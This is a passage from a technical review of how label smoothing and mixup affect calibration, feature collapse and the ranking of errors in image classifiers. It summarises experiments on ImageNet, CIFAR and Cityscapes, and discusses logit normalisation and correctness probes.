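so everything that $T$ reveals about the input is information about its label. For ten equally common classes, both sides equal 3.32 bits with hard targets and about 2.60 bits with smoothing of 0.1. Here too, the ideal solution for hard targets keeps nothing about individual training images beyond their label.

Kudo points out that a network with compressed outputs could still keep redundant information in its hidden layers and discard it only at the end. To test this, he pasted handwritten digits, which had no bearing on the correct class, over parts of CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to classify the photographs with and without label smoothing. He then trained new classifiers to identify the digit from the penultimate layer. They did considerably worse on the smoothed networks, so the information loss did reach that layer.

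This matters for predicting errors because blur, poor lighting and covered objects are also unrelated to the class but make mistakes more likely. If smoothing removes traces of them along with the digit, a correctness probe loses useful evidence. But Kudo's probes identified which digit covered the photograph, which may have little to do with how much of the object remained visible. A network could lose information about the digit and still retain signs that the photograph was hard to classify.

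Researchers can also confine collapse to the end of a network. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, added two fixed layers that encourage collapse just before the classifier, and used a training penalty to keep activations spread out in the main part of the network. In one 17-layer network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, probes for new classes had an average error of 41.9% on the main part and 66.4% on the collapsed layers. The collapsed layers were better at out-of-distribution detection. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, they wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 87.6% for the main part.

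All these networks used label smoothing of 0.1, so smoothed targets are compatible with varied features a few layers before the output. The experiment included no hard-target networks, so it can't isolate the effect of smoothing, and its fixed layers and penalty make it unlike ordinary training. Tight clusters can also make some kinds of uncertainty easier to detect, as the OOD result illustrates, because an unfamiliar object often falls outside every cluster. This may not help detect a misclassified poodle, whose features may lie well within a cluster.

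### The missing probe comparison

A brief search found no vision study that trains correctness probes on matched networks, some trained on hard targets and others on smoothed ones. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) trains a small neural network as a correctness probe on a hidden layer of an image classifier. It applies label smoothing to the probe's right-or-wrong labels and doesn't compare classifiers trained on different targets. Kudo has the matched classifiers but probes them for a digit. Training probes on several layers of his networks with right-or-wrong labels would directly test whether smoothing makes errors harder for a probe to detect.

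## Label smoothing and the ranking of errors

Without such a probe comparison, the closest evidence is how well the outputs of matched networks rank their errors. The usual score is the top softmax probability, and label smoothing makes it a worse guide to errors. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues measured this effect in image classification and segmentation and derived an explanation from the gradient of the loss. They worked with output probabilities and logits, and found that the logits retain some of the ranking information that the top probability loses.

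Two imaginary networks show how calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. Each classifies 100 images and gets 80 right.

| Network | More confident 60 images | Less confident 40 images | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | confidence 0.99, 57 right | confidence 0.90, 23 right | 0.154 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed targets | confidence 0.85, 51 right | confidence 0.725, 29 right | 0 | 0.59 |

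The hard-target network is overconfident in both groups, while the smoothed network's confidence exactly matches its accuracy in each. But a developer who accepts only the more confident group gets 3 errors in 60 from the hard-target network and 9 in 60 from the smoothed one.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define this loss, the ranking error. At a given coverage, it is the accuracy on the inputs the model is truly most likely to classify correctly, minus the accuracy on the inputs the model accepts. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't reduce this error.

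### The extra push on the largest logit

Let $q_k$ be the true probability that an input belongs to class $k$. For a sharp photograph one class has nearly all the probability, while a blurred one might be a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with 0.4. With hard targets, the average gradient for each logit is the output minus this true probability:

$$p_k - q_k$$

With smoothing of strength $\alpha$ it becomes

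$$p_k - \Big[(1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\Big]$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves what smoothing adds:

$$\alpha\,q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. The term $\alpha/K$ is the same for every logit and therefore doesn't affect the softmax. If $e$ is the chance that the predicted class is wrong, its true probability is $1-e$, and the extra push down on the largest logit is

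$$\alpha(1-e) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With 1,000 classes, label smoothing of 0.1 reduces the expected target for the predicted class by 0.0949 for an input with a 5% chance of error and by 0.0399 for one with a 60% chance. If the network is equally confident about both, smoothing lowers the largest logit more than twice as strongly for the input with the lower chance of error.

The contrast is even greater for the gaps between logits, which determine the softmax. Suppose all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival class. For the safer input, smoothing pushes the gap between the predicted class and its rival down by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09. For the riskier input, the predicted class has a true probability of 0.4 and the rival 0.6, so the downward push is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.02. The negative sign means that smoothing increases the lead of the less likely class.

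In practice each training image has a single label, so a prediction is either right or wrong. The extra push on the largest logit is 0.0999 when the prediction is right and −0.0001 when it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues designed MaxSup to correct this asymmetry.

A perfectly fitted network would keep its ranking, because its output for each class would equal the smoothed target $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$, which increases with $q_k$. True top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 would become 0.8551 and 0.3601, in the same order. Two inputs with the same confidence would also have the same chance of error, so they would receive the same extra push on the largest logit.

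Real networks fit some inputs better than others. A network may output a top probability of 0.9 both for an input with a 5% chance of error and for one with a 60% chance. According to Xia and colleagues, label smoothing worsens the ranking of errors in such cases, because it lowers confidence more for the prediction that is more likely to be correct.

The derivation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. With hard targets, the gradients on the largest logit for these two inputs are −0.05 and 0.5, so ordinary training already pushes the riskier prediction down. With smoothing, they are 0.0449 and 0.5399. The riskier prediction is still pushed down more strongly, but the difference between the gradients shrinks by 10%, from 0.55 to 0.495. Stronger smoothing should therefore damage the ranking more, but a 10% weaker correction does not necessarily make the ranking much worse.

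The argument is also about training examples, while the errors of interest occur on new ones. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, smoothing pushes every largest logit down equally. Xia and colleagues found the same damage on CIFAR-100, where networks often classify nearly all training images correctly. The imbalance there must arise earlier in training or in how the network generalises.

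### Experiments on ImageNet and Cityscapes

For ImageNet, Xia and colleagues trained a 50-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each from scratch with hard targets and with smoothing of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. They augmented the images only with random cropping and mirroring, leaving out mixup because it also softens the labels. They split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 10,000 for choosing settings and 40,000 for evaluation.

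For segmentation, they used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which every pixel has a class such as road or pavement. The network had a 101-layer backbone pretrained on ImageNet. They evaluated it on 400 images, using the same 5,000 randomly chosen pixels from each image for every smoothing strength.

Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks answered everything. As the networks rejected more inputs, the smoothed ones became worse than the hard-target ones, and stronger smoothing did more harm. To keep errors on ImageNet to 1%, all the smoothed networks would have to reject nearly every image. In one street scene, both segmentation networks labelled part of a pavement as road. The hard-target network ranked these pixels as much more uncertain, whereas the smoothed one was extremely confident about them. The entropy of the output and the sum of its squared probabilities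 deteriorated as measures of uncertainty in much the same way as the top probability.

To test inputs that the networks fit less well, Xia and colleagues mixed the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They then accepted the 9,088 images (10%) with the most confident predictions.

| Network and target | Accepted sketches | Errors among sketches | Errors among photographs | Errors overall |
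|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer, hard | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 50-layer, smoothing 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| 50-layer, smoothing 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| 50-layer, smoothing 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Transformer, hard | 559 | 6.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Transformer, smoothing 0.1 | 859 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Transformer, smoothing 0.2 | 1,161 | 13.9% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
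| Transformer, smoothing 0.3 | 1,470 | 20.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

The smoothed networks accepted more sketches and misclassified a larger share of them. In the 50-layer network, the number of accepted sketches with a wrong label rose from 74 with hard targets to 647 with smoothing of 0.3. Lower accuracy can't explain this increase, because smoothing reduced the error rate on the full mixture. The result is consistent with the idea that smoothing does the most harm where the fit is poor, but it isn't a direct test of the gradient argument, because the networks never trained on sketches.

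Smaller experiments extended the finding to text and tabular data. On film reviews, a recurrent network trained with smoothing made fewer errors overall but had a worse area under the risk-coverage curve. Smoothing also worsened this measure in small networks trained on records of bank marketing and online shopping. The effect was weaker on the tabular data, and the networks' high accuracy left few errors for measuring it. These tasks had only two classes, and the smoothing strength was 0.6, much higher than usual.

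Smoothing had much less effect on another kind of uncertainty ranking. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports how closely a model's uncertainty follows disagreement between human annotators. The correlation was 0.487 with hard labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 across the smoothing strengths. Smoothing at a strength of 0.2 did bring the outputs closer to the distribution of human labels, with a KL divergence of 0.175 compared with 0.226 for hard labels. The flat correlation is unsurprising, because smoothing softens every target equally. Annotator disagreement also differs from a model's errors, which include confident mistakes on images that people find easy.

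### Accurate classifiers that rank errors poorly

These experiments may help explain why some very accurate ImageNet classifiers are poor at detecting their own mistakes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found this pattern when they evaluated 523 published classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. The worst by AUROC was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network that classifies about 86% of images correctly. If its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every error, it could answer that 86% without a mistake. Instead, its accuracy on accepted images never exceeded 95%, however many images it rejected. The best-ranked network, a vision transformer, reached 95% accuracy while answering 80% of images, and 99% while answering 47%.

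Calibration and ranking were only loosely connected in the survey. Across all 523 networks, those with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC (rank correlation −0.44). The correlation was stronger among 33 residual networks (−0.74) but reversed among 28 networks from the XCiT transformer family (0.76), where networks that ranked errors better tended to be worse calibrated.

Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the public training code for many of the weak rankers, including the EfficientNet-V2 family. This makes smoothing a plausible cause, but the training recipes also differ in architecture, training data and the use of mixup. Some of the best-ranking vision transformers may be counterexamples. Galil and colleagues list them as trained with label smoothing, although Xia and colleagues could not confirm this from the original papers or code.

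Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, while the survey by Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved both. Most of the networks whose AUROC improved in the survey had a fitted temperature below 1, meaning that their original outputs were underconfident. Temperature scaling can change the order of top probabilities across inputs when there are many classes, so the two studies may differ only because they tested different networks.

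### Information in the largest logit

For each of the matched networks, Xia and colleagues grouped test images by their top softmax probability and compared the largest logit of right and wrong answers within each group. With hard targets, the two distributions were similar. With smoothing, the largest logit was on average higher for wrong answers at the same top probability. The difference was clear in the 50-layer network and less obvious in the transformer and the segmentation network, where it showed mainly at high confidence.

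The largest logit thus provides evidence of error that the top probability lacks. It is still a poor score by itself, because it also rises with the network's confidence. A useful score has to relate it to the other logits, and Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, had already proposed one. They subtract the mean logit $\mu$, divide by the length of the resulting vector, and take the largest entry:

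$$s(z) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert_r}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_r = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

At $r=2$ the denominator is the vector's ordinary length, and a higher $r$ gives more weight to the vector's largest entries. The developer chooses the $r$ that gives the best risk-coverage curve on labelled held-out images. This logit normalisation leaves the network and its predicted classes unchanged.

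Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 images to choose settings and 45,000 to measure the results, and repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives AUROC for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| Top probability, temperature fitted to log loss | 0.811 | 0.865 |
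| Top probability, temperature fitted to risk-coverage | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Largest logit alone | 0.635 | 0.788 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.874 | 0.855 |

Normalisation raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by about 0.10. The plain gap between its two highest logits, which needs no tuning, achieved most of that improvement. Both scores reduce the influence of the hundreds of low logits, which suggests that those logits made the top probability a poor score. VGG16 did not improve, and Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the top probability in such cases. Their best scores clearly helped 58 of the 84 networks, after which the area under the risk-coverage curve depended almost entirely on a network's accuracy. Fewer than 500 images were enough to choose $r$ well.

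Better ranking didn't bring better calibration. A temperature fitted to log loss reduced average ECE from 0.131 to 0.030 but improved ranking only modestly. A version of logit normalisation that still outputs probabilities improved ranking much more but had an average ECE of 0.108. The networks that benefited most tended to be underconfident, and Cattelan and Silva suspected that label smoothing and mixup were causes.

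The 84 networks differ in too many ways to confirm this. The matched networks of Xia and colleagues provide better evidence. Normalisation greatly improved the ranking of the smoothed networks and barely changed the ranking of the hard-target ones. In the transformer and the segmentation network, it brought the smoothed versions close to their hard-target counterparts. In another street scene, however, a large misclassified area kept a high confidence rank after normalisation, with either kind of target.

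### Why normalisation works after subtracting the mean

Xia and colleagues explain the method by a difference between the softmax and the normalised score. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged but, if the logits are positive, lowers the largest logit's share of the vector's length. Take three classes with logits (5, 1, 1) and (7, 3, 3). Both give a top probability of 0.965. Without subtracting the mean, and with $r=2$, the normalised scores are

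$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2+1^2+1^2}} = 0.962, \qquad \frac{7}{\sqrt{7^2+3^2+3^2}} = 0.855$$

The second input has the larger maximum logit and gets the lower score. This is the correction needed, because at the same top probability, a smoothed network's wrong answers tend to have larger maximum logits than its correct ones.

But the actual method subtracts the mean, which makes the two cases identical. Subtracting the means, 2.33 and 4.33, turns both vectors into (2.67, −1.33, −1.33), with a score of 0.816. The three-class example therefore can't explain why the method works in practice.

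Pairs like this hardly occur in the networks that Xia and colleagues trained. In the 50-layer network with smoothing of 0.2, the mean logit was about 0.003 and varied between images by only about 0.001. Outputs and targets both add up to 1, so the gradients across an input's logits add up to zero. Plain gradient descent then leaves the sum of the class weight vectors where it started, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero, so the mean logit ends up almost zero. Subtracting it changes little, and two images with different largest logits must also differ in the pattern of their other logits.

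The paper's appendix describes that pattern. When the 1,000 logits of an image are sorted, the highest few vary much more between images than the rest. These few dominate both the softmax and the length of the logit vector. If they rise together, the mean of all 1,000 hardly moves, so subtracting it doesn't undo the change. The largest logit then makes up a smaller share of the length, because the next-highest logits have grown too. Xia and colleagues confirmed that, among test images with similar top probabilities, the normalised score generally fell as the largest logit rose.

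A ten-class example shows that the effect can remain after subtracting the mean, even when two inputs have the same top probability. Both inputs below have a top probability of 0.82. For one, the model spreads the remaining 0.18 evenly over the other nine classes, and for the other, it gives most of the 0.18 to a single class. The scores use $r=5$, the best value for the network just described.

| Other nine probabilities | Largest logit, mean subtracted | Normalised score |
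|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0.02 | 3.34 | 1.000 |
| One of 0.14, eight of 0.005 | 4.26 | 0.986 |

The input with a strong rival has the higher largest logit and the lower normalised score. The difference is small, but only the order matters for rejecting inputs. Smoothed targets train the network to spread the remaining probability evenly across the other classes, so we would expect that pattern on inputs the network fits well. This evenly spread remainder lowers the top probability, as doubt would, but has almost no effect on the normalised score. Xia and colleagues don't report whether their networks' errors tend to have one strong rival, so this part of the explanation remains an inference.

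By the same reasoning, the method must fail with two classes, because subtracting the mean always leaves two logits of equal size and opposite sign. The normalised score is then $2^{-1/r}$ for every input, so it can't rank them. No other score based on the two probabilities would help, because a single number determines both. If smoothing worsens the ranking of errors in a two-class network, as it did for film reviews, any remaining evidence has to be in the hidden states.

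### What this implies for a probe

With many classes, the usual score misses part of the evidence of error in a smoothed network's output because it keeps only the highest of the 1,000 probabilities. Cattelan and Silva point out that their score needs only the softmax probabilities, since taking their logarithms recovers the logits up to a constant, which disappears when the mean is subtracted. Information about errors can therefore seem hidden inside a smoothed network when a better formula would find it in the output.

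The penultimate layer determines the logits, so it also contains this evidence, but a linear probe might not find it. A linear probe can easily compute the logit of one particular class, or the gap between the logits of two particular classes. But no single weighted sum of activations can reproduce the normalised score, because the score depends on the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to, and on powers of all the others. The task would be much easier for a probe that received the top probability and the largest logit, or the logits sorted by size.

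Xia and colleagues trained no probe on hidden states, so their results don't show whether smoothing also removed evidence that never reached the logits. The tight clusters in the penultimate layer suggest that it might have. Rabanser and Papernot found that correcting scores using a network's features improved ranking more than rescaling the scores did. This indicates that hidden states can add useful information, but they didn't compare training targets. Such a comparison would need the normalised score as a baseline, as well as the top probability.

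## Mixup and other interpolated examples

Unlike label smoothing, mixup changes the inputs as well as the targets, and the softness of each target depends on the proportions in which two images are blended. A network trained on hard targets gets no examples between a cat and a dog, so its confidence can jump from one class to the other at any point between them. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction gradually, so that as the blend goes from all cat to all dog, the cat probability falls from 1 to 0 at the same rate as the cat's share of the image.

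The cross-entropy of a blend splits into two ordinary losses:

$$H(\tilde y,p) = \lambda H(y_i,p) + (1-\lambda)H(y_j,p)$$

On average, this is the same as training on the blend with a hard label that is "cat" with probability $\lambda$ and "dog" otherwise. Mixup therefore treats a blend as an input that could belong to either class. But photographs that are hard to classify, such as blurred ones, may look nothing like an overlay of two images, so a network can output the right probabilities for blends and still be overconfident or underconfident on real inputs.

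### Mixed inputs and mixed labels

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan et al.) measured how well calibrated the output probabilities were after training with different targets. The table gives the results for an 18-layer residual network, in percent.

| Target | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, $a$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
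| Mixup, $a$ = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

Moderate mixing improved both accuracy and calibration. Stronger mixing gave almost the same accuracy but a much higher ECE, because it made the network underconfident. The benefit of moderate mixing also lasted, with no upward trend in calibration error after 1,000 passes through the CIFAR data. By then the hard-target networks had reduced their training loss to zero, but the mixup networks had not.

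Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as in standard mixup but gave each blend the hard label of the image with the larger share. This did not produce the calibration gain of full mixup on any of several datasets, so they concluded that the soft labels play a significant role. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, found a less clear-cut difference with a 34-layer network. On CIFAR-10, mixing only the inputs reduced ECE from 3.7% to between 1.9% and 2.7%, while the best setting of full mixup reached 2.0%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE from 13.0% to between 8.1% and 10.5%, while full mixup reached 3.1%. Blended inputs alone can improve calibration, but mixed labels lower confidence much further when a network is very overconfident.

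Lower confidence is only an improvement if the network was overconfident to begin with. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, averaged the ECE of several residual and densely connected networks on each of five datasets:

| Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3.4 | 11.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
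| Mixup | 4.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 18.1 |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100. Maroñas and colleagues argue that it makes confidence change smoothly across the input space regardless of how many examples of each class occur in a given region, which calibration depends on. The output would be calibrated only if real class proportions also changed linearly between examples. They attribute their disagreement with Thulasidasan and colleagues to using deeper networks. That explanation is doubtful, since deeper networks tend to be more overconfident and so should benefit more from mixup. The averages suggest a simpler explanation, that mixup lowered confidence everywhere, which helped on the one dataset where hard targets had left a large calibration error.

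### Better calibration with worse error ranking

Mixup also worsened the ranking of errors, which a general reduction in confidence could have left unchanged. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per method, and used the top probability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE of a 110-layer residual network from 4.14% to 2.97% and that of a densely connected network from 2.96% to 1.39%. The table gives AUROC for these two networks and a wide residual network.

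| Data and network | Hard | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-10, dense | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100, dense | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.853 |

Label smoothing did more damage than mixup in all six comparisons. The effect of mixup on CIFAR-100 was small enough that variation between runs could explain part of it.

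Mixup can harm error ranking even when it raises accuracy, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the damage. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a slightly different training schedule. In the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.7% but lowered AUROC from 0.901 to 0.862. The paper reports similar harm to error ranking on ImageNet.

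A developer may still prefer the mixup network. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.0891 with hard targets to 0.0874 with mixup, because the network made fewer errors overall. But the excess area over a perfect ranking at the same accuracy, which isolates ranking quality, rose from 0.0497 to 0.0534.

Mixup did better than hard targets at some thresholds. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of the 110-layer network's right answers also accepted 45.0% of its wrong ones with hard targets, but only 41.2% with mixup. The share also fell with mixup in the other three networks, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. Since AUROC averages over all thresholds, mixup's worse AUROC must come from stricter ones, where the accepted answers include confident mistakes. According to Zhu and colleagues, both mixup and label smoothing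 lower the confidence of right answers, so fewer of them rank above these mistakes.

Their 2024 paper relates this to a decomposition of a model's expected loss. Let $S$ be the output probabilities, $Y$ the label, $Q$ the true class probabilities for the input, and $C$ the class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output $S$. For a suitable measure of divergence $d$, such as the one that corresponds to log loss,

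$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The grouping term is positive when inputs with different chances of error receive the same output. Suppose a network has confidence 0.8 on 100 images, and its answer has a 95% chance of being right for half of them and a 65% chance for the rest. The calibration error is zero, but the grouping term, using squared error on the confidence, is 0.15² = 0.0225. Zhu and colleagues argue that mixup and label smoothing reduce the calibration term but erase information about how hard each image is. They illustrate this with the distribution of confidence in a label-smoothed network and don't estimate the grouping term for mixup.

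A correctness probe could recover part of this loss if the hidden states still separated the two kinds of image. We can't tell from the AUROC results whether they do, because those results use only the top probability. The other logits may also contain some of the missing evidence, as they do after label smoothing.

Calibration and ranking can improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two training methods that look for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised its AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938. The combined method changes how training optimises the weights and doesn't soften the targets.

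Mixup seems to help networks detect unfamiliar inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of STL-10 and tested it with images of other classes. The AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones was 0.806 with hard targets and 0.833 with mixup. When random noise replaced the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.733 with hard targets and 0.959 with mixup. However, Zhu and colleagues found that methods designed for OOD detection often made errors on familiar classes harder to detect.

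### Calibration after temperature scaling

A developer can correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling, so calibration before scaling may be the wrong basis for comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared mixup with hard targets on four datasets, with four sizes of residual network and three mixing strengths. Mixup gave a lower ECE in about 60% of the 48 comparisons before scaling, but a higher ECE in 39 of them after scaling. The table gives ECE before and after scaling for the 110-layer network, in percent.

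| Data | Hard | Mixup, $a$ = 0.1 | Mixup, $a$ = 0.5 | Mixup, $a$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.43 → 0.75 | 2.46 → 1.08 | 8.04 → 1.28 | 13.8 → 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78 → 0.83 | 2.55 → 1.08 | 6.55 → 0.95 | 10.5 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9 → 2.64 | 5.95 → 1.37 | 3.91 → 3.21 | 7.50 → 3.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.7 → 1.36 | 9.76 → 1.55 | 2.16 → 1.52 | 4.98 → 2.26 |

Light mixing on CIFAR-100 was a clear exception, and it outperformed hard targets with all four sizes of network.

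Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), had already reported that training methods which hold down confidence can make a network harder to calibrate afterwards. To find out which part of mixup is responsible, the 2023 paper splits it into a systematic change and random noise. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the average share of the dominant image and $\bar y$ the average label. The systematic part of the target is

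$$y'_i = \bar y + \bar\lambda\,(y_i - \bar y)$$

When classes are equally common, this is label smoothing of strength $1-\bar\lambda$. At $a=1$, $\bar\lambda$ is 0.75 and the strength is 0.25, so with ten classes the correct class has a target probability of 0.775. At $a=0.1$, the strength is about 0.06.

Wang and colleagues then trained four reduced versions of mixup. One applied only the systematic change to inputs and labels, and another mixed labels but not inputs. The other two kept hard labels and mixed either only inputs or only images of the same class. After temperature scaling, the first two versions had much higher ECE than the hard-label versions, but the hard-label versions were always less accurate than full mixup. So the mixed labels that make a network look better calibrated at first also seem to limit how much temperature scaling can improve its calibration.

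Mixup had the higher ECE in 40 of the 48 comparisons even when Wang and colleagues chose the temperature on the test images themselves, so a poor choice of temperature doesn't explain its disadvantage. Shrinking all logits by the same factor doesn't explain it either, because a temperature below 1 would restore them. This suggests that mixup changes the logits of different inputs by different factors, which can make easy and hard inputs harder to tell apart.

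A network can remain miscalibrated after temperature scaling and still hold the information needed to correct it. In a two-class problem, suppose the logit gap should be 3 for one group of inputs and 1 for another. A hard-target network with gaps of 6 and 2 is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 corrects both. No temperature can correct both gaps in a mixup network that has 1.5 and 1.3, because division preserves their ratio. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 12 would recover 3 and 1, so the network still separates the groups. The information is lost only if the gaps become equal or too close to tell apart given the noise. The drop in AUROC is better evidence that the top probability loses information, because no correction that preserves the order of the scores can reverse it.

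Several of the differences in ECE are also small. On CIFAR-10, for example, the 110-layer networks all had ECEs between 0.83% and 1.08% after scaling, and binning errors matter at that level.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023), by Chidambaram and Ge, proves that if a network fits its hard training labels perfectly, temperature scaling performs worse the more the classes overlap. With many classes, it eventually does no better than random guessing. Where classes overlap, nearly identical inputs have different labels, and a network that memorises those labels is confident where it should be uncertain. A single temperature can't lower its confidence there without also lowering it for the clear cases. Training on a modified mixup loss can still give reasonably good calibration on such data. Whether mixup helps or harms may therefore depend on how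 ambiguous the data are.

### Blended examples in the hidden layers

Mixup requires different penultimate-layer activations from label smoothing. An even blend of a cat and a dog should have equal logits for those two classes and much lower logits for the others. If the class templates have similar lengths, the blend's activations should be equally far from the cat and dog templates and farther from the rest. A blend that is 90% cat needs a cat logit $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, above its dog logit, while one that is 60% cat needs a gap of only about 0.4. Blends should therefore lie along paths between the clusters, in order of their mixing weights.

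If real images follow the same pattern, one that resembles both a cat and a dog will lie partway along a path and get a low top probability, while one that looks like a clear example of the wrong class will lie inside the wrong cluster, and mixup does not move it out. This geometry is inferred from the targets rather than measured. It would fit the threshold results above, in which mixup networks did slightly better with low-confidence errors but worse with high-confidence errors.

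Manifold Mixup, a variant by Verma and colleagues, blends hidden states as well as inputs. It encourages class representations that vary in fewer directions. If the lost directions contained evidence of error, a probe would have less information for detecting mistakes. Thulasidasan and colleagues found no consistent advantage in calibration. For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes, the ECE was 22% with Manifold Mixup and 4.7% with ordinary mixup. With 2,000 passes, Manifold Mixup's ECE fell to 6%.

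A proof by Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, explains why soft targets can make a model ignore useful evidence. They consider a linear model with two classes, $y=\pm1$, and two groups of input features. One group, $\mathcal{L}$, hardly varies within a class. The other, $\mathcal{H}$, varies more but separates the classes by a wider margin. With hard targets and weight decay, at least half of the squared length of the optimal weight vector belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. With label smoothing or mixup of any strength, the weights on $\mathcal{H}$ satisfy

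$$\lVert w_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert < O\big(\lVert\Sigma_{\mathcal{L}}\rVert\big)$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathcal{L}}$ is the covariance of the steady features after reversing the signs of one class. As these features become constant within each class, the weights on the varying ones go to zero.

For label smoothing, this happens because the best logit gap is finite. With two classes and smoothing of 0.1, it is $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. Suppose a steady feature is always 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, while a varying feature lies between 1 and 5 for the first class and between −5 and −1 for the second. A weight of 29 on the steady feature gives every example the best gap. No weight on the varying feature can, because its largest values always produce five times the gap of its smallest. With hard targets, a larger gap is always better, and weight decay penalizes the weight of 29, so training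 favors the varying feature, which needs a smaller weight to produce the same gap. The proof for mixup is similar but requires considering each blending weight separately.

Chidambaram and Ge tested this with photographs of airplanes and automobiles. In the training images, they replaced one colour value of one pixel with a small number that identified the class, and they left the test images unchanged. Linear models trained with mixup or label smoothing relied on that pixel and had high test error at every strength of mixup or smoothing. Models trained with hard targets and weight decay had much lower test error. A small neural network showed the same pattern when the background colour of handwritten digits identified the class.

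Blur and lighting also vary within a class, so a model whose output ignores varying features may lose evidence of likely error. But in a linear model the features are the inputs, so a probe could still use them. If a network's final layer behaved this way on unchanged hidden states, mixup would increase a probe's advantage over the output without making the hidden states less readable. Training also changes the hidden states, which the proof doesn't cover. For general models, Chidambaram and Ge show only that the loss rises with the variance of the output within each class or, for mixup, among blends of the same two classes in the same proportions. None of these studies trained a correctness probe, so they don't test how mixup affects readability.

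### Variants that change the labels or the mixing

Several methods try to keep mixup's accuracy gain while avoiding its unreliable labels. A teacher model could supply better labels, but the methods below don't use one.

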